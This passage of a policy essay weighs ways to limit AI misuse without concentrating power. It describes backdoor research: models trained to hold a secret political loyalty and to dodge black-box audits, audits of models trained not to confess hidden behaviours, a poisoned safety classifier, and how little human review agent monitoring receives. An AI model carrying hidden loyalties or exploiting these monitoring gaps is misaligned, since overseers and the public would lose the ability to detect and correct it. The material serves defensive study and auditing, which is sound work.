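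Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful mainly as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, though some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Similarly, the head of an AI company can release a model whose users might eventually harm millions of people. This suggests that safety depends on how each company makes decisions as well as on how many companies there are. Five companies that each obey one person may be more dangerous than five in which several people must approve a release.

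The best argument for a single Western project is that companies could stop racing one another and pool their computing power. A larger lead over China might also leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these benefits would follow. China might merge its own projects in response, bureaucracy could use up much of the lead, and a government that had justified the single project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

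Forethought's researchers tentatively conclude that centralising AI development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, because of the power it would concentrate, but they consider the question very uncertain. A government could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by banning the project from political lobbying. But a monopoly would follow such rules only as long as somebody could enforce them, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. The researchers specialise in risks from concentrated power, which may make them more alert to this danger than to others, but their reasoning on this point is persuasive.

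Several governments could instead build AGI together. Forethought explored this option in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a mostly unfinished series that it does not plan to continue. No single president would command such a project, but if every member could block a decision, the most pessimistic or hostile member could stop all the others. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example.

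Other proposals would put existing companies under public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026), who writes for a left-wing news outlet, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot be left to oligarchs. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed buying stakes or sharing profits. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer objects that officials would end up choosing which companies and technologies succeed. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

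Public ownership would make abuse by company leaders less likely and abuse by the government more likely. Sanders's plan might leave the number of developers unchanged, but the developers would be less independent than they looked if one government owned half of each.

### What the companies want

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in an interview on 23 August 2026 that a few companies or people might control AI, leaving everyone else without a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also feared that people afraid of losing control of AI would give up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reads this as a veiled reference to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for stronger government regulation in June. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks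 facing AI's future*, reports that in September Altman named loss of control and concentration of power as the two main risks and welcomed a federal safety framework.

Altman's warning is consistent with what OpenAI's founders said in 2015, but OpenAI is now one of the few companies that could hold such power. It keeps its strongest models closed, though it released two open-weight models in 2025. It also has an interest in arguing against strict safety rules, because it would have to follow them. These interests do not make the warning wrong, but a company that acted on it would accept outside limits on its own leaders as well as criticising its rivals.

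The main statement in favor of wider access is NVIDIA's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, the AI developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and within ten days it had more than 270. The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI. They also dispute that closed models are safer, writing that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and that concentrating advanced capabilities behind a few of them makes these risks worse.

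The signatories are right that a closed model can fail without outsiders noticing, but its developer can at least repair or withdraw it. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains from having more developers and users. Microsoft rents out computers to run models on, and Mistral publishes open-weight models. Konwinski co-founded Perplexity, which signed the letter.

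OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign at first. In *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, 杨 points out that both sell closed models and were preparing to list their shares. OpenAI signed later. Fortune (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, also opposed a possible ban on Chinese models, saying "having more models is a good thing". Brockman had given $26 million to a political group supporting Trump, whose administration would decide on any ban.

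Anthropic has released no open-weight models and declined in July to endorse them. It says it is concerned about misuse, and its threat reports contain evidence supporting that concern. But restricting open-weight models would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and a large company can meet expensive safety rules more easily than a new company can.

Konwinski instead proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share computing power and frontier-scale models. Konwinski accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It might still train people who could check those companies' claims without working for them, which would be worthwhile even if the commons never built the best model.

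Scott, who writes for the left-wing news site Truthout, thinks the open-weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier* would both leave corporate power in place. Wider use of open weights would make AI harder for society to avoid, while government-backed management of the frontier could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Scott is too quick to treat the letters as compatible, since slowing frontier development would cost the leading companies a great deal. But the criticism of open weights is right about ownership, because a thousand businesses could each run and adapt their own copy of a model and still rent their computers from the same few firms.

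## What could limit misuse without concentrating power?

A classifier that blocks questions about viruses makes misuse by users less likely, but the developer's leaders can switch it off. Publishing a model's weights has roughly the opposite effect, because it lets outsiders match the leaders more closely but gives criminals a copy that nobody can monitor. To avoid this trade-off, a proposal has to reduce misuse both by users and by those in control, and few do. Companies already have commercial and legal reasons to restrict their customers, so most new ideas concern governments and the companies' own leaders.

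### Published rules for how models behave

Several developers publish model specifications, which describe how their models should respond to different kinds of request. Forethought wants these documents to forbid models from helping with coups as well as crimes. For example, a model that does AI research would refuse to plant a hidden loyalty in its successor, even if the chief executive asked. Each company would write its own rules, and governments could require certain ones through contracts or legislation.

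Publishing a model's rules lets outsiders check whether it follows them. But outsiders can test only the version they receive, and for research, companies also keep "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes restricting access to these models. A company could require two people to approve each use, or record every request. It could also stop making such models, but technical staff often retrain models in their research and could train one to stop refusing requests.

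Rules work poorly against a plan split into harmless-looking pieces. Lobbying, for example, is legal, and searching an army's software for flaws may be part of protecting it. Forethought therefore recommends that companies also review activity over many sessions, taking into account each user's role and duties. Such reviews would also help against outsiders. The Yemeni group that used Claude to write rocket software spread its work over many sessions to hide its purpose.

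### Monitoring developers' own use

People inside AI companies see very little of what their AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that staff read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

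Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about agents that pursue their own goals, but the same gap could hide an executive's abuse. Suppose ten of the 100,000 flagged transcripts concerned an order to plant a hidden loyalty. If staff picked 50 at random, they would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. In practice, other AI systems filter and summarise the transcripts first. This should improve the odds considerably, but it makes the check depend on software the company's leaders control.

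Pistillo and colleagues want the American testing centre CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, to set a standard for reporting how much reviewing and decision-making companies have handed over to AI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. With regular figures like these, officials could estimate how many people could still notice an improper order.

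Forethought would go further and have companies disclose who uses their most powerful AI, for what, and with how much computing power. The companies would share this with independent auditors, government officials and legislators from all the major parties, including the opposition, because the governing party might benefit from any abuse. Auditors would also have to check the reports, since a company could leave out whatever its leaders wanted to hide.

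Companies can make abuse harder to commit and easier to detect. Different teams could control different stages of a model's development, so that no single manager could alter all of them. After training, the company could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters them, and store copies in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but it would not show whether somebody had secretly made the model loyal to a particular person or group during training.

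### Audits for hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is one that somebody has planted on purpose, but intent is hard to establish. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes the case of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which turned out in July 2025 to consult Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a hidden loyalty, but nobody could tell from the answers alone.

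In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to secretly favour one politician, then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

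Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone. They tried five techniques, such as questioning a model directly or making it continue a reply they had begun. None revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that hidden loyalties exist, or even when the auditor knew what triggered this one. When the auditor knew which politician the model served, the best result was 17%.

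Testing every possible beneficiary would quickly become impractical for an auditor. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries, 1,000 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, it would take 20 million conversations.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random samples from each training set. Five of the seven samples given the most worrying rating were poisoned when one sample in eight was poisoned overall, and one of three when the share was one in 32. A single suspicious sample may be enough to start an investigation. But these counts are very small, and the poisoned samples openly encouraged extreme acts. Other researchers have passed traits to a model through training data that looks innocent.

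An auditor can also examine a model's internal workings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with others on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and the researchers had trained it not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58% by using a second model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall. On the hardest type of model to audit, the tools averaged 22%.

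These rates include easily noticed behaviours, such as constant flattery, so they may overstate how well auditors would find a hidden loyalty. They may also understate how well auditors could do, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model that had none.

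Passing such an audit would provide only modest reassurance. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden loyalty, and an audit detects 58% of those models with no false alarms. A model that passes would have a 0.42% chance of having a hidden loyalty. With a detection rate of 22%, the chance would fall only from 1% to 0.78%. But even a weak audit might deter an executive if getting caught meant prison.

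A useful audit requires work from both researchers and governments. Researchers need methods that work when nobody knows whom a model secretly serves, and they need to measure false alarms and repeat their tests on much larger models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives one reason for hope: a hidden loyalty has a specific beneficiary. An auditor can therefore check whether a model treats one politician or company differently from similar ones.

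Governments need the authority to require access. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code. A company that admits auditors voluntarily can withhold the training data, which was the most useful evidence in the Qwen experiment. The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model for evaluation, but CAISSI still depends on the developer's consent.

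Governments can also pay for work that companies have too little reason to fund. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe four defences that they consider significantly underdeveloped: securing the computers used for training, checking the data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use. They propose that American intelligence agencies test the companies' security while private specialists try to poison frontier models, so that developers learn which defences fail. They also want the government's research agencies to fund better detection.

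A government should not be the only auditor, however, because it might want the AI to be secretly loyal to it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have secret access to frontier companies through insiders by the time AI research is automated. Auditing software is also a target. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to give a safety classifier a hidden weakness. The agenda recommends that governments get their auditing tools from a different source than the models they audit.

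### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Leaders could also misuse AI without giving it a hidden loyalty. A president could openly order government AI systems to break the law, and systems trained only to obey would comply. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call such systems "AI henchmen". A soldier ordered to kill the president's rival has a legal duty to refuse and may go to prison for obeying, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI system. In a less extreme case, AI systems at a tax agency could pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of why.

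O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want government AI agents to refuse to violate a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. In the United States, Congress could make this a condition of funding agencies to buy and run AI. An agency would then have to show through a specified test that its AI agents follow the law before it used them for surveillance, prosecution or policing. Leading companies already instruct their models to obey the law, but an instruction is much weaker than proof that a model will obey the law when its user is the head of state.

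*Law-Following AI* (2025), a longer legal article on the same idea, would let an AI agent sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal, because an agent that stopped whenever it was unsure about the law would be useless.

The main objection is that somebody still has to decide what the law means. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 workshop on law following AI* replies that the law, unlike morality, has established ways to settle disputes over its meaning. This is true, but courts took about six months to rule in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, and robots given a disputed order to close a legislature could not wait that long.

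Until a court rules on whether an order is lawful, the person giving it may be the one who decides. American presidents claim authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a requirement for law-following AI might conflict with this authority, though they think there are good arguments that it would not. If an AI system had to accept the president's interpretation, a legal memo could be enough to make it carry out an illegal order. The law could list a few acts that no memo can authorise, such as using force against legislators. Someone would still have to write the list, but legislators could do so before a crisis, when they would not know whose plans it would obstruct. For other extreme actions, military AI could require approval from several independent people, as 80,000 Hours suggests.

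Laws can also be incomplete or unjust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems that never resist the law would create problems too. A regime that controlled parliament could legalise persecution and then use law-abiding AI to carry it out. Law-following AI is therefore better at preventing a coup than at restraining a dictatorship that already writes the laws. Planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system may be legal today, so legislators would have to ban it before a law-following model had a legal reason to refuse.

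The effect on misuse by users would be smaller. Fraud and theft are illegal, and most commercial models already refuse obvious requests for help with them. A criminal with an open-weight model could retrain it to ignore the law, just as criminals remove other safeguards.

### Principles for government use and several suppliers

Legislatures could also limit what officials may do with AI that works as intended. Forethought proposes that government AI not serve partisan interests, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. The second rule is easier to check, because inspectors can count armed robots and look up who can give them orders. Partisan use is harder to define because every government uses public money to carry out its party's programme. An AI system that drafts a minister's speech, for example, could be doing either public or party work.

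Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty. If an army has one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all its systems are compromised. With three independent suppliers, this chance falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to about 14%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones. A few disloyal battalions from one supplier might be enough for a coup if the rest of the army hesitated.

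The suppliers must also be independent in practice. If three companies all build on the same open-weight model or train on the same poisoned data, a single attack could compromise all of them. Systems from different companies could monitor one another, but this becomes much less useful if one company's models are far more capable than the others.

Having several suppliers helps protect a government from dependence on any one company, but it does less to protect citizens from that government. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and lost its place as a supplier after insisting on limits to military use. A government with more alternatives can more easily drop a supplier that objects. If the law imposed the same limits on every supplier, the government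 could not escape them by changing companies.

A leader determined to seize power could try to repeal such principles first. Forethought concedes this but argues that some measures, such as limits built into a supplier's system, are hard for one person to remove. Leaders also have a reason to support these measures while nobody knows who will control the most powerful AI, since any of them could become the victim of someone else's coup.

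### Independent criteria for access

Companies currently set most of the criteria for their trusted access programmes, though Anthropic works with the American government to review applications for its highest level of cyber access. Konwinski objects to a few companies deciding "who can work at the frontier" and which research to permit. A company could, for example, exclude a critic or a potential competitor and call it a safety decision.

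An independent body could set the criteria instead. Medicine offers a model, since drug companies do not decide who counts as a doctor. The body would accredit biologists and security researchers, publish its reasons for refusing people and hear appeals. Companies would accept its decisions, but could suspend a user whose activity looked dangerous.

Shared accreditation could also reduce misuse by users. Someone banned by one company can now try another, whereas losing a shared accreditation would shut them out of every participating company. But a malicious scientist with a respectable job would still pass, and one mistaken approval would open several companies' models at once. The accrediting body could also come under the influence of the companies or a government. If it answered to the White House alone, it might exclude foreign researchers for political reasons. Including several governments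 and scientific societies would make this less likely, but would probably also slow the body's decisions.

### Early access for small organisations and poorer countries

Forethought recommends giving powerful hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Project Glasswing already gives about 200 organisations this kind of early access, but few hospitals or town councils could use such a model even if they had it. A national computer emergency team or a charity could scan their systems and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The hospitals and councils would never control the model, so they could not use it to attack anybody.

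Fixing a widely used program at its source protects users in every country, provided they install the update. Scanning is therefore most valuable for software that only one country or organisation uses, such as a tax database or a hospital's records system. These systems often have few staff to repair them, so reporting flaws might achieve little without money for repairs.

The body that runs the scans would learn about weaknesses in systems across the country. An intelligence service could keep them secret and use them against the government's opponents. The danger would be obvious in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to help build a national surveillance platform. The scanning body should therefore be separate from the police and intelligence services, and should have to tell each system's owner what it finds.

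### Public computing and a research commons

Outsiders who cannot afford to study frontier models can hardly check AI companies. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars and says universities essentially cannot access state-of-the-art systems. Governments already pay for some research computing. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in 2025, cost about £225 million, far less than a frontier developer spends.

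Konwinski's research commons would give scientists shared computing power and models, along with technical support. Konwinski argues that having less money than the companies might even push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

The commons could be especially useful for auditing. Researchers could plant loyalties in large models and compare ways to find them, as Lamerton and Roger did with small ones. But even with enough computing power, they would need the developer's permission or a legal right of access to inspect a closed model.

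Konwinski takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but does not explain how the commons would prevent members from misusing its models. The commons would need its own safeguards, records of use and rules for admission. It would also need several funders, because a sole funder, whether a government or a company, could decide which research to stop.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the first person to learn that an executive wants an AI model with a hidden loyalty or one that runs unmonitored. Forethought recommends secure channels for reporting such plans and protection from retaliation, as a failsafe when other transparency measures do not work. Legislatures would create the protection, and an authority outside the company would need to receive the reports and have the power to act on them.

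California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it isn't clear that a hidden loyalty would count as one before it put lives at risk. A better law would name hidden loyalties and secret access to models without safeguards as things employees may report. It could also add accredited outside evaluators to the people who may receive reports, which would help employees in the position of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. The law could protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details by limiting what employees may pass on and to whom.

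Whistleblowing also depends on having people who know what is happening. If AI agents do most of a company's work, there may be nobody left to object. Forethought suggests keeping employees involved in AI development after AI could replace them, and configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. Automatic alerts could produce many false accusations, since a novelist or a historian might ask similar questions. They would also fail if an executive had secretly made the system loyal to them.

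### The proposals compared

In the table, "missing" means that the ratings rest on argument alone.

| Proposal | Does it reduce misuse by users? | Does it restrain those in control? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules for models, tested by outsiders | Yes, if the safeguards work | Partly, since leaders may have other versions | Many tests of safeguards against users; missing for coups |
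| Monitoring of developers' own use | Slightly, by exposing stolen access | Yes, if outsiders can check the records | Figures show little human review; missing on whether monitoring stops abuse by leaders |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Slightly, by finding loyalties that outsiders planted | Yes, if detection improves | Experiments show low or uneven success; missing for frontier models |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Slightly beyond existing safeguards | Yes, while courts and legislatures remain independent | Missing |
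| Principles for government use | No | Yes, if someone can enforce them | Missing |
| Several independent suppliers | No | Yes against companies, much less against governments | Missing |
| Independent criteria for access | Yes, if companies share bans | Partly, by limiting favouritism | Missing |
| Early access for small organisations and poorer countries | Yes, if they can fix the flaws | Slightly, by making systems harder to seize | Glasswing partners found many flaws; missing for small organisations |
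| Public computing and a research commons | Uncertain, because members could misuse it | Partly, by training independent experts | Missing |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Slightly, when a company ignores misuse | Yes, while people still do the work | Missing for AI companies |
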